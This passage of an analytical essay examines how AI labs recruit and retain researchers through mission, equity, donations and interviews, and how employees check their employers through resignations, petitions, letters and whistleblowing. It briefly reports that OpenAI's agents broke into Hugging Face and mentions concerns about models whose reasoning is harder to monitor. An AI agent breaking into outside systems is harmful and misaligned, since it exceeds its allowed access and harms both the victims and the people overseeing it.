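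Many researchers may simply want to work for whichever lab is ahead. Those who join a leading lab get to work on the best models, and its success may help their reputations. In June 2026, Google's best models often ranked outside the top five on public leaderboards, behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI and some Chinese labs. SignalFire suggested that Anthropic's popularity with programmers was helping it recruit them. This explanation fits Karpathy's statement and most of the flows out of DeepMind, but not the departures from OpenAI to Meta in 2025, when Meta was behind.

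Hiring also partly determines how the labs rank. When a lab recruits excellent people, its models improve and its shares become more valuable, which lets it raise money for more chips and recruit again. By 2026, Anthropic offered a public mission, fast-growing equity, plenty of computing power and some of the best models. Researchers could have joined it for any of these reasons.

### Why Thinking Machines lost its founders

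Palazzolo's *The $10 Billion Enigma of Mira Murati* reports that every researcher Meta tried to hire from Thinking Machines in summer 2025 refused. By May 2026, 13 of the company's 42 founding members had left, according to The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health*. That is 31% in about fifteen months. SignalFire's data shows that 33% of OpenAI's recruits left within two years. Four of Thinking Machines' six co-founders had left by the end of July.

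Mission explains the refusals better than the departures. Thinking Machines was still a public benefit corporation when these people left, and most of those whose destinations are known went to OpenAI or Meta. Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz returned to OpenAI in January 2026, three months after it reorganized and removed the limit on investors' profits. If they had first left OpenAI because they doubted its commitment to its mission, they had little new reason to trust it when they returned.

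Expected equity gains can explain why Tulloch refused Meta in the summer and accepted a few months later, even if Meta had not improved its offer. Late in 2025, Thinking Machines was discussing a new investment at a $50 billion valuation, about four times the previous one, which gave its early staff a strong financial reason to stay. But TechCrunch's *Meta's loss is Thinking Machines' gain* still gave the valuation as $12 billion in 2026. Anyone who doubted that the start-up would reach the higher valuation could get a safer and possibly larger sum elsewhere.

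The desire for computing power and the wish to work at a leading lab draw researchers to the same employers. When the three left in January, the start-up had released one product, a tool for adapting other developers' models, and had no widely available model of its own. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the lack of clear product plans had frustrated some of its employees, although the company had since resolved this.

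The same person suggested that OpenAI saw a chance to damage the start-up's fundraising, because investors dislike seeing founders leave. If so, OpenAI could gain even by paying the researchers more than their work was worth to it. Suppose a founder's work would be worth $20 million to OpenAI, and weakening the competitor would be worth another $10 million. OpenAI would gain from hiring the founder for anything under $30 million. A small lab with a strong mission would then have to outbid a rival that was paying partly to harm it.

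Not every departure fits one of these explanations. Thinking Machines dismissed Zoph, who disputes its reasons and was apparently already planning to leave. He returned to OpenAI but left again within six months. Weng said she had been ill more often in the past seven months than ever before. Her new work at OpenAI, on using AI to improve AI, may still be demanding, but it freed her from the duties of a co-founder. Thinking Machines can still recruit despite losing founders. It has about 140 staff and has continued to hire people from Meta, Apple and Microsoft.

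### Why Shazeer left Google twice

Shazeer helped build an early chatbot at Google and left in 2021, frustrated that the company was slow to release it. He is widely thought to have written an anonymous memo that criticized Google as bureaucratic and afraid of risk. Google spent $2.7 billion to get him back and made him co-lead of Gemini. He left for OpenAI less than two years later.

Google had given him nearly everything a parent company can offer. He probably made hundreds of millions of dollars from the Character.AI deal, and as co-lead of Gemini he had access to far more computing power than almost any other researcher. So a higher salary or more computing power would have given him little reason to move. OpenAI's expected stock market listing might have mattered more, though perhaps not much to someone already so rich.

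There is no sign that mission decided Shazeer's move from Google to OpenAI either. If he had wanted the strongest public commitment, he would have had to prefer OpenAI's foundation to Anthropic's trust. That is possible, but nothing he has said publicly suggests it. His earlier departure from Google makes it more likely that he still found the company too slow. Another possible reason is that OpenAI was ahead of Google at the time. The two explanations are hard to separate because a slow company tends to fall behind.

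Google's caution is partly a result of who owns it. Its defenders say that it has billions of users and existing profits to protect, and that it owes its shareholders a duty not to put these at needless risk. Such a duty can slow a lab down, which is the opposite of what critics of OpenAI's reorganization feared. It can also lead ambitious researchers who want to release models sooner to leave for faster-moving labs with a public mission.

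### Evidence that would separate the explanations

A change in one advantage at a time would help to show which of them researchers value.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Mission | Departures rise after a lab breaks a public promise, although its pay and models stay competitive |
| Expected equity gains | Fewer researchers join a lab once its share price has stopped growing quickly |
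| Research freedom | People leave for start-ups or universities that offer less money and fewer chips |
| Computing power | Researchers leave soon after a lab cuts their share of chips, and stay when it restores it |
| Joining the leader | Hiring changes direction within months when another lab's models move ahead |

Google has since released Gemini 4, which was still in preparation when Hassabis stepped back. Zeki collected its data in August, too early to show whether better models are keeping people at DeepMind. If people keep leaving at the same rate while Google's models are among the best, the company's bureaucracy and publishing rules become more likely causes.

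OpenAI's reorganization in October 2025 weakened the limits on profit at a known date, so it might have provided a similar test of how much mission matters to researchers. But OpenAI's share price also rose over the following year and its models improved, and either change could have attracted recruits who would otherwise have stayed away. A useful test would need to compare people who had joined for different reasons, such as safety researchers and product engineers, to see whether the safety researchers left sooner.

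Records of job offers would be more informative than records of moves. Stern could measure what scientists gave up because he knew which offers each of them had turned down. AI labs often learn what their rivals have offered a candidate, but they rarely publish it. SignalFire puts Anthropic's offer acceptance rate at 95%, but that figure doesn't account for the pay those people could have had elsewhere or for anyone who never applied.

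## Hiring for mission when shares make employees rich

A lab whose shares are worth little attracts few applicants who want to get rich. Once the shares are valuable, people who would never have considered the lab apply too, and they can all say that they care about its mission. Suppose 200 committed people and 50 who mainly want money apply each year, so that four in five applicants are committed. If the second group grows to 1,800 while the first stays the same, only one applicant in ten is committed.

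### How much Anthropic's employees gained

Anthropic's $81 billion listing in November 2026 made most of its staff rich on paper. Employees held options, which let them buy shares at a fixed price, and restricted stock units, which become shares if the employee stays long enough. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) valued the two together at $232.5 billion, based on the offer price of $83 a share, and divided that by about 5,300 employees to get an average of $43.9 million each.

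This average is a poor guide to what a recent recruit has. About $85 billion of the total was in unvested stock units. Employees must pay an average of $2.91 a share to exercise their options, and they will also owe tax.

The date someone joined matters more than any of this. An early recruit's options on $1 million of stock at $2.91 a share would have been worth about $27.5 million at the offer price, after subtracting the cost of buying the shares. The founders' holdings reported in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) imply that the last private price before the listing was about $59. A recruit who got $1 million of stock units at that price would have had $1.4 million at the offer price. Many researchers joined recently. If Anthropic's research staff kept growing by 152% a year, the average rate in Zeki's data, about three in five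 had been there for less than a year.

Anthropic has published totals rather than individual holdings, so outsiders have to estimate how the shares are distributed. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites estimates that nearly every employee had more than $1 million and up to 2,800 had more than $10 million. If so, at least 2,500 people had less than a quarter of the average. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies* (Fore, 2026) gives an estimate of 598 employees, excluding the founders, with over $100 million. CNBC gave a lower count of 400 or more.

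### The question about the stock going to zero

*Anthropic candidates face blunt money question in job interviews* (Mills, 2026) reports, citing one unnamed source, that Dario Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. Every applicant has a culture interview with an employee nominated by colleagues. One applicant remembered being asked how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Others recalled a more general question about trading revenue for safety. A former employee told Mills that interviewers work from suggested questions, not a full script, which may explain the difference.

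Anthropic has held culture interviews from the beginning, but two former employees said this question was added later. By 2025, candidates were describing it on Blind, an anonymous site where people discuss their employers. One wrote that they had admitted they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer".

Applicants have good reason to prepare a better answer to the culture question. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that some spend more than $4,000 on coaching, while base salaries for staff software engineers run from $320,000 to $405,000. Aline Lerner, who founded a coaching company, told Bloomberg that spending a few thousand dollars could bring a candidate an extra $200,000 in salary. Much of this coaching is probably technical, but a coach who knows the culture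 question can help candidates rehearse for that too.

### When a test separates applicants

Screening means setting terms that lead different kinds of applicant to make different choices. Let V be how much more the job is worth to an applicant than their best alternative, and let c be how much they give up by meeting a requirement. They will meet it if c is at most V. The requirement separates committed applicants from the rest only if c is at most V for the committed and greater than V for everyone else.

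A question with an obvious right answer fails this test. If the job is worth $1.5 million more than the alternative, anyone will pay $4,000 for coaching on what to say. Committed people may not need the coaching, but the $4,000 they save is far too little to separate them from the others.

In the pool of 2,000 applicants described above, 200 are committed. If all of them answer well and a tenth of the others reveal that they aren't committed, the committed share of those who pass rises only from 10% to 11%. If the question screened out half of the others, the share would be 18%. A question that applicants don't expect might do that well, but anyone applying since August 2026 could have read about this one.

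Screening for mission could also reject the wrong people. The candidate on Blind was honest about wanting the stock to keep its value, and a less honest candidate would have passed. Honesty is useful in someone who may one day have to report that a model is dangerous.

The interview is still useful. Interviewers also ask about a moral quandary the applicant has faced, and a past sacrifice is harder to invent because former colleagues can confirm whether it happened. Some applicants will withdraw because they dislike lying. Those who take the job know that managers might put safety ahead of the share price, so they have less reason to feel cheated if that happens.

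Amodei also asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. Recruits who came for the stock can give this reason as easily as they can give a good interview answer. But giving it may still do some good. Fore reports that Amodei thinks rivals often look more closely at Anthropic's policies as a result, and fear of losing recruits could lead a rival to adopt a safety practice even if the recruits were insincere.

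### Two applicants and four offers

In this example, a committed applicant and a money-motivated one each have a rival offer worth $1.5 million a year. The lab offers $0.6 million in salary and $2.4 million in stock. The committed applicant values the mission at $0.6 million a year, as in earlier examples, and values each dollar that goes to charity as much as 60 cents of their own. The money-motivated applicant places no value on the mission or on money that goes to charity.

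| The lab's terms | Worth to the money-motivated applicant | Worth to the committed applicant | Who accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full package after an interview question | $3.00 million | $3.60 million | Both |
| Package cut to $1.2 million | $1.20 million | $1.80 million | Only the committed applicant |
| Full package, but three-quarters of the stock must go to charity | $1.20 million | $2.88 million | Only the committed applicant |
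| Full package, with an optional gift of a quarter of the stock that the lab matches one for one | $3.00 million | $3.72 million | Both |

The pay cut and the compulsory donation both leave the money-motivated applicant with $1.2 million, so that applicant takes the rival's offer. The committed applicant much prefers the donation, because they care about what the charity receives. If the rival raised its offer to $2.5 million, the lab would lose the committed applicant under the pay cut but keep them under the donation rule. However, the lab saves no money under the donation rule, since it still pays out $3 million.

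### Lower pay, fixed offers and lockups

A lab can choose what to offer new recruits, even though it cannot take back the cheap shares it gave its early staff. Someone who joined Anthropic in December 2026 would get stock at the market price and miss the earlier gains. Anthropic could cut new grants until only committed people accepted them, but it would then struggle to hire as many people as it wants. In August it had more than 500 open positions, many in sales. In less well-paid jobs, low pay would also favour applicants with family money over equally committed people without it.

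Anthropic does not negotiate its offers. According to Built In, a technology jobs site, pay depends on a person's level, and even people with competing offers have little room to bargain. This policy tests commitment to the mission only in people with higher offers elsewhere, who are mostly the most sought-after researchers. A researcher with a rival offer of $3.4 million would have to value the mission at $0.4 million or more to accept a fixed $3 million, while an engineer whose next best job pays $1 million would accept whatever they thought of the mission. Fixed offers may also make interview coaching more valuable, since the surest way for candidates to get more money is to persuade interviewers that they belong at a higher level.

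A lockup bars shareholders from selling for some time after a listing. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that most holders of Anthropic's stock face a lockup of up to 180 days, and the founders face one of up to 365 days. A longer lockup would be a poor test of commitment, because it would mostly select people who were patient or expected the price to rise. Slow vesting has a different flaw, because it is most effective at retaining the people who care most about the money.

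### What a donation shows about the donor

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its equity donation programme. The company adds three shares for each share that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for each share from newer employees. Anthropic's careers page listed a limit of a quarter of an employee's grant for the one-for-one match, according to The Verge's *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity*.

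The size of the match affects who gives. Suppose an employee values a dollar for charity at v times a dollar of their own, and the company adds m dollars to each dollar given. Ignoring tax, the employee gains from giving if v(1 + m) is greater than 1. Without a match, v has to be above 1, so only people who put the charity ahead of themselves will give. The threshold falls to 0.5 with a one-for-one match and to 0.25 with a three-for-one match. A generous match therefore brings in more donations, but each one is weaker evidence of commitment.

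Matching attracts committed people better than it identifies them. In the table, it adds $0.12 million to the job's value to the committed applicant and nothing for the other. A pay rise of the same amount would have appealed to both.

However, a generous person may not care about AI safety in particular. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) describes how charities that work on extreme poverty and wild animal welfare are preparing for donations from Anthropic employees. An employee who joined to earn money for those causes might be selfless and still want Anthropic to grow as fast as possible.

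TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock, which would bring about $53 billion in matching shares. The average match would be 2.3 to one, so about two-thirds of the pledged stock must have qualified for the three-for-one rate. This suggests that longer-serving staff pledged most of the stock. They may be more altruistic than later recruits, but they also had more stock and a better match. Employees had pledged the equivalent of about 9% of their options and stock units at that share price.

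All of Anthropic's shareholders bear the cost of matching. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, noted that the company gave prospective investors some indication of this cost by reporting a non-cash expense.

A donation programme attracts altruists only if they trust the lab to run it. A person familiar with the matter told The Verge that OpenAI had used the possibility of donating equity to recruit people but was about 18 months late in allowing donations. Some staff had received six-figure grants in 2019 that had since grown enough for them to give away millions.

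### What the founders and the company have promised

The founders' pledges to give away 80% of their shares were worth $112 billion in total at the offer price. In the prospectus, Anthropic calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not settled the timing, the amounts or the recipients. A founder who never meant to give anything could have made the same pledge. Breaking it would damage a founder's reputation, especially with employees who believed it, but keeping it would cost each founder about $16 billion.

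A founder who fulfils the pledge still has a say in how the founders vote their joint controlling share. Sataua explains that this requires keeping only 2% of the ordinary shares the founder had at the listing. The pledge covers only wealth, although Dario Amodei wrote in a January essay, quoted in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026), that those at the forefront of the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power".

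The company's own commitment is firmer, since Anthropic has already put 846.8 million shares, or 5% of its stock counting employees' options and similar claims, into its Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. But Anthropic wholly owns the fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company chose a limited liability company over a charity so that it could switch between forms of giving, such as donations to nonprofits and payments to particular groups of people. Anthropic rules out using the fund's stock for lobbying or political giving.

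An attorney general could have held a charity to its purpose. Anthropic has not announced when its fund will start to pay out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) pointed out that in October the company had also not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money. A recruit can therefore be sure that Anthropic has set the shares aside, but not that anyone outside the company will benefit from them by a given date.

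The fund's value could grow faster than Anthropic's. Each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline, the board can choose to add another 2% of its stock to the fund. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the offer price, so the first addition could come at $124.50 a share. The fund would then own 7% of a company worth 50% more, making its stake worth 2.1 times as much as before.

### What wealth does to the people already there

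Money can make employees more independent, because someone who no longer needs a salary can object to a decision or resign without worrying about the rent. Fore reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and another 35% after Anthropic announces its results for 2026. If the share price held steady, a person with $10 million of vested stock could raise $4.5 million before tax and live on it for many years.

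The other $5.5 million would still depend on Anthropic's share price, which closed at $87.64 on November 23 and at about $105 a week later. An employee with 100,000 unsold shares gained roughly $1.7 million that week, more than four years of a staff engineer's base salary. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) warns that insiders' locked-up shares could weigh on the price over the next year. Until the lockup ends, employees who fear that a safety decision will lower the price cannot sell most of their shares beforehand.

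Unvested stock ties people more closely to the company. Anthropic's $85 billion of unvested stock units averages about $16 million per employee, although outsiders don't know how evenly it is spread. Someone with $100 million in vested shares can afford to give up another $16 million, but a recent recruit may have little else. Early employees, who joined when the mission was a larger part of what Anthropic could offer, can therefore most easily act on their convictions. Newer employees, whose motives reportedly worry Amodei, have more to lose by leaving.

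From the spring of 2027, several hundred employees will be able to sell enough shares to retire in great comfort. Whether they stay will be a better test of commitment than any interview, because they will be giving up free time for pay they don't need. Staying will still be imperfect evidence that they believe in the mission, since they might also stay for the computing power, their colleagues or the influence.

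Pledging stock to charity does less to free employees' judgement than it might seem. The employee with $20 million of stock in the earlier example loses $2 million if the price falls by 10%. If they have pledged $5 million with a one-for-one match, the same fall costs them $1.5 million and their charities $1 million. With a three-for-one match, the charities lose $2 million. An employee who cares as much about the charities as about their own wealth therefore has more reason to protect the share price than before the pledge, and may find it easier to oppose a costly safety measure because the money is for other people. When the share price fell from about $95 to $87.64 in November, the estimated total value of all employees' pledges, the matching shares and the Public Benefit Fund fell by $12 billion.

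Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, a couple who fund AI safety and global health work, were early investors in Anthropic. According to Pollard, they moved their stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting from it personally. The nonprofit will still have more to spend if Anthropic's shares rise. To judge the company without a stake in its share price, donors would have to sell the shares, or have the charity sell them, and invest the money elsewhere. Many of Anthropic's employees cannot do that with most of their stock until the spring.

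## Employees as a check on their employers

Employees who think their lab has abandoned its mission can complain or leave. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman called these responses voice and exit, and argued that managers pay more attention to complaints from people who could easily leave. Few workers could do so more easily than leading AI researchers. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that labs give them wide freedom to air their views on social media. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives have to prioritize safety and embrace regulation to keep such people.

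A lab that recruited on its mission has more to lose from a public complaint. Suppose 1,000 researchers each value the mission at $600,000 a year, as in the earlier examples, and a colleague resigns, saying that the lab has broken its promises. If 100 of them believe the colleague, the lab may have to raise their combined pay by up to $60 million a year to stop them from taking offers they used to refuse. A lab with no mission would only have to replace the person who left.

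Leaving can also harm the mission. Hirschman noticed that when exit is easy, the people who care most tend to leave first, and the organization loses its best critics. Employees also don't always favor caution. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to leave to put pressure on directors who believed they were protecting the mission.

### The 2024 departures from OpenAI

In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI. They had led its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by 2023, but Leike said the team had struggled to get enough. As he left, he complained that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", according to Fortune (2024). A week later, Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, announced that she was leaving too and suggested that OpenAI was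 sowing internal divisions.

Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month to continue similar research. He still had a frontier lab's computing power to work on the problem he cared about, so leaving OpenAI did not require him to give up his career. This was worse for OpenAI than losing him to a university, because a direct competitor gained a well-known researcher and could point to his move when recruiting others.

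OpenAI broke up the Superalignment team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a similar pattern at Meta and Google, in which a company sets up a team to study the harm its products might do, then loses interest and cuts the team's funding. Some of the team's idealistic members speak out, and the company dissolves the team, saying the work is now everyone's responsibility.

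The departures may still have had some effect. Two weeks after Leike resigned, OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee, which is now the foundation committee that can halt a release. OpenAI had also just begun training a new model, which gave it another reason to create the committee. Sam Altman was one of the first members, so it was a weak check on him until he left it that September.

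### How OpenAI used equity to keep former staff quiet

Few people who left OpenAI before May 2024 criticized it in detail. One possible reason, which Vox revealed that month, is that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company and to keep the promise itself secret. Anyone who refused could lose equity that had already vested.

OpenAI's terms made it expensive for employees to speak freely after leaving. Suppose a researcher had $3 million of vested equity and $2 million unvested. Resigning would normally cost them the unvested $2 million, but they could then say what they liked within the limits of confidentiality. Under OpenAI's terms, keeping the right to criticize the company could also cost them the vested $3 million. Long-serving employees tended to have the most vested equity, and they were also likely to know the most about how OpenAI had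 changed.

The secrecy of the agreements probably did further damage. Recruits who heard no complaints from former staff might have concluded that those staff were satisfied, without knowing that the agreements made their silence weak evidence of it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on OpenAI's governance team, refused to sign. He said the equity he stood to lose was about 85% of his family's wealth. His refusal left him free to talk and gave people a reason to believe him, since someone who only wanted attention probably wouldn't have risked that much money.

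After the Vox report, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. Within about a week of the report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units and released them from their promise not to disparage the company, except where the promise was mutual. The evidence that the exposure caused this change is strong, because OpenAI quickly withdrew the specific terms that former employees had exposed.

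Former employees who own OpenAI shares still have a financial reason not to criticize the company, but one person's criticism will rarely change the share price much. The exit agreements discouraged criticism far more effectively because they put a person's entire holding at risk for a single critical remark.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked labs to stop using non-disparagement agreements to suppress criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous way to report concerns, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes fail. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, while much of what worried them was legal.

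### Brockman's donation and OpenAI's position on state laws

In 2026, OpenAI staff objected to a political donation by Greg Brockman, one of the company's founders. Brockman and his wife Anna had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a group that campaigns against candidates who favour stricter AI regulation or limits on data centers (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). Some OpenAI researchers openly criticized the group.

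On June 1, OpenAI tried to distance itself from the donation. It wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had given nothing to such groups, that Brockman's support was personal and that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". At the end of September, Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million.

*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which draws on internal Slack messages, credits employees with making the president, Brockman, back down. This is the clearest case in 2026 of staff changing an executive's decision. They objected to one specific act by someone who worked with them every day and could stop at no cost to the company. However, Brockman was also facing a backlash outside OpenAI. By the time he gave way, five weeks before the midterm elections, Leading the Future had already spent tens of millions of dollars.

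Staff influence on OpenAI's policy toward state laws is harder to establish. In its 2025 proposals for the government's AI Action Plan, OpenAI warned against "layers of laws and bureaucracy". But in 2026 it backed a transparency bill in Illinois, and in September it endorsed four California bills, one of which would set up a system of independent organizations to assess AI risks. Employees told Curi they had helped bring about the change.

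Lehane (2026), who runs OpenAI's global affairs, gives a different reason in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, writing that the company had reconsidered some bills "in light of the recent jump in capabilities". The two explanations overlap, because researchers are the first to see such a jump and explain it to everyone else. Lehane himself cites an essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who called for "extreme caution".

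As a third explanation, people close to the companies told Curi that executives now see some regulation as inevitable and want to influence what it requires. If so, OpenAI might have changed its position even without pressure from staff, though perhaps later. Its support also came after all four California bills had passed the legislature, so it could help persuade the governor to sign them but could not affect the vote.

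### The petition to "pace the frontier"

In July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a joint statement with 1,171 signatories. They warned that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

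The signatories did not ask any lab to slow down by itself. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down, and that no one yet has the technical and political means to slow all of them together. A researcher could therefore sign without asking their employer to give up anything to a rival.

Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both publicly supported the petition. Their support is weak evidence of pressure from employees, because Dario Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders and OpenAI's Pachocki all signed it. At Anthropic, at least, leaders already agreed with the petition. There was disagreement at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg published an argument against centralized control of AI on the same day, while his chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the petition.

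According to a letter from three former colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition. That is about a tenth of OpenAI's 2025 workforce, compared with the 97% of employees who signed the November 2023 letter, when their own equity was at stake. The petition's main achievement was probably to show researchers and politicians how many people at rival labs had the same worry. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he had signed to help establish "common knowledge" that labs might need to coordinate.

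### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on September 8 that he was leaving Anthropic. He complained of unsafe development practices and said people were underestimating AI's capabilities, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He accused AI labs of gambling with people's lives.

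Coxon gave up equity to leave Anthropic two months before its shares began trading. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Mills (2026) in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. Giving up stock is good evidence that he was sincere, and better evidence than a job applicant's answer about the stock going to zero, which can be rehearsed. He could still be wrong about the risk.

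Several colleagues then endorsed Coxon's concerns while staying in their jobs. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan. Hubinger's reply may have been more awkward for Anthropic than the resignation. A company can describe someone who leaves as disaffected, but Anthropic relies on Hubinger, among others, to make its models safe.

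When Curi described the episode three weeks later, those colleagues were still at Anthropic. The company's tolerance may have helped it keep them, since safety researchers have less reason to resign if they can say publicly that the work is unfinished. But there is no clear link between the resignation and any change in how Anthropic develops its models. Coxon also criticized competition among labs, which Anthropic could not end by changing its own rules.

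### Letters about military work

Curi reports that employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed letters at important moments in their companies' dealings with the government, and that researchers complicated Anthropic's attempt to reach a deal with the Pentagon. The staff's influence on that dispute is hard to judge because Anthropic's leaders had their own objections.

The effect of employee protest is easier to judge in an older case at Google. In 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used Google's AI to help the Pentagon analyze drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons. The employees had asked for both, so the link between the protest and Google's decisions is strong. But Google dropped the weapons promise in February 2025. Because the promise was company policy,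 managers could change it once they had less to fear from a protest, and the employees had no way to enforce it.

### The three dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

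OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). The company told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details. A week later, it added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

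Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied leaking information to the press about a new type of model whose reasoning would be harder to monitor, and described each person's conduct.

| Person | Conduct at issue, according to the letter | Their explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Communication with METR | It was his job, and OpenAI was still writing its policies for an unprecedented investigation |
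| Balesni | Sharing material with people outside OpenAI while working on joint commitments with other labs | He removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed |
| Wang | Opening a sensitive email to an executive | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it and reported the mistake within minutes |

The two sides disagree mainly about the rules. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the three say they followed the norms of the time. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the policies and the messages. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish evidence about former staff, but Korbak says the company did not give him its reason in writing even in private.

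OpenAI had previously fired a safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in 2024 for an alleged leak, a case Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner said he had shared a planning document with outside researchers for feedback, after removing anything sensitive. Safety researchers often need outside advice, so they may be more likely than other staff to break confidentiality rules, or to give an employer a reason to say they have.

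Whatever OpenAI's motive was, the dismissals could discourage other employees from discussing problems with outside evaluators. Suppose an employee with $5 million of unvested equity sees a 5% chance that OpenAI will fire them for such a conversation, which gives it an expected cost of $250,000. The employee could avoid most of that risk by following clear rules, but if the rules are unclear, it may be safest not to have the conversation.

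In their letter, Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups and to keep Altman's September promise to give independent evaluators access like an employee's. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Altman at the end of October to protect whistleblowers. Their party was in the minority, so they had little power to make him answer.

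### What California's whistleblower law covers

California's SB 53, which OpenAI says it supported, has protected some AI whistleblowers since January 2026. It covers employees of frontier developers whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They are protected if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law's transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

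The second condition meets one demand in the 2024 open letter, because an employee can report a danger even if the lab has broken no law, but the protection depends on whom the employee tells.

| Who receives the information | Does SB 53 protect the employee? |
|---|---|
| California's attorney general or a federal authority | Yes |
| A manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem | Yes |
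| A large developer's anonymous reporting channel, which the law requires | Yes |
| An outside evaluator such as METR | No |
| A journalist or the public | No |

Under SB 53, a lab cannot use a contract to prevent a protected report, so an exit agreement like OpenAI's could no longer stop a covered employee from warning the attorney general. The law does not stop a lab from restricting public criticism. It would not have protected Coxon's posts or Korbak's conversations with METR.

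A covered employee who sues first has to show that a protected report probably contributed to their dismissal. The lab then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired them anyway for legitimate reasons. That standard is demanding, but evidence that the employee mishandled confidential information could meet it. Policy staff, engineers and recruiters may not be covered if managing these risks isn't part of their job.

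### How few people have this leverage

Curi describes the influential researchers as a "small cadre". They are mainly people who can make models more capable, whereas many of the employees with the most reason to object work on safety or policy. Losing the leader of a training run might set a lab back months, while losing a policy researcher may not delay the next model. Leike was unusual in being both a critic and someone a rival was eager to hire.

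A safety researcher can gain leverage by winning the support of colleagues who train models, as happened with the petition. But those colleagues have to care enough to risk their own projects and equity. Managers can also divide them by giving the few they most need what they want, such as more computing power.

Even those few may lose leverage as AI does more of the research. Lehane writes that OpenAI's agents can already do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days, and that the company aims to build automated researchers under human supervision. If 300 of a lab's 1,000 equally productive researchers threaten to leave, that puts 30% of its research at risk when people do all the work, but only 3% when agents do nine-tenths of it.

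The loss would be larger if the 300 were the people who knew how to direct and check the agents. Automation might therefore give a few supervisors more power for a time, while most of their colleagues lost theirs. But a lab could satisfy or replace a few supervisors more easily than several hundred researchers. Employees who want lasting safeguards have reason to seek laws and binding agreements now, while their employers still depend on their work.

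### Should researchers influence public policy?

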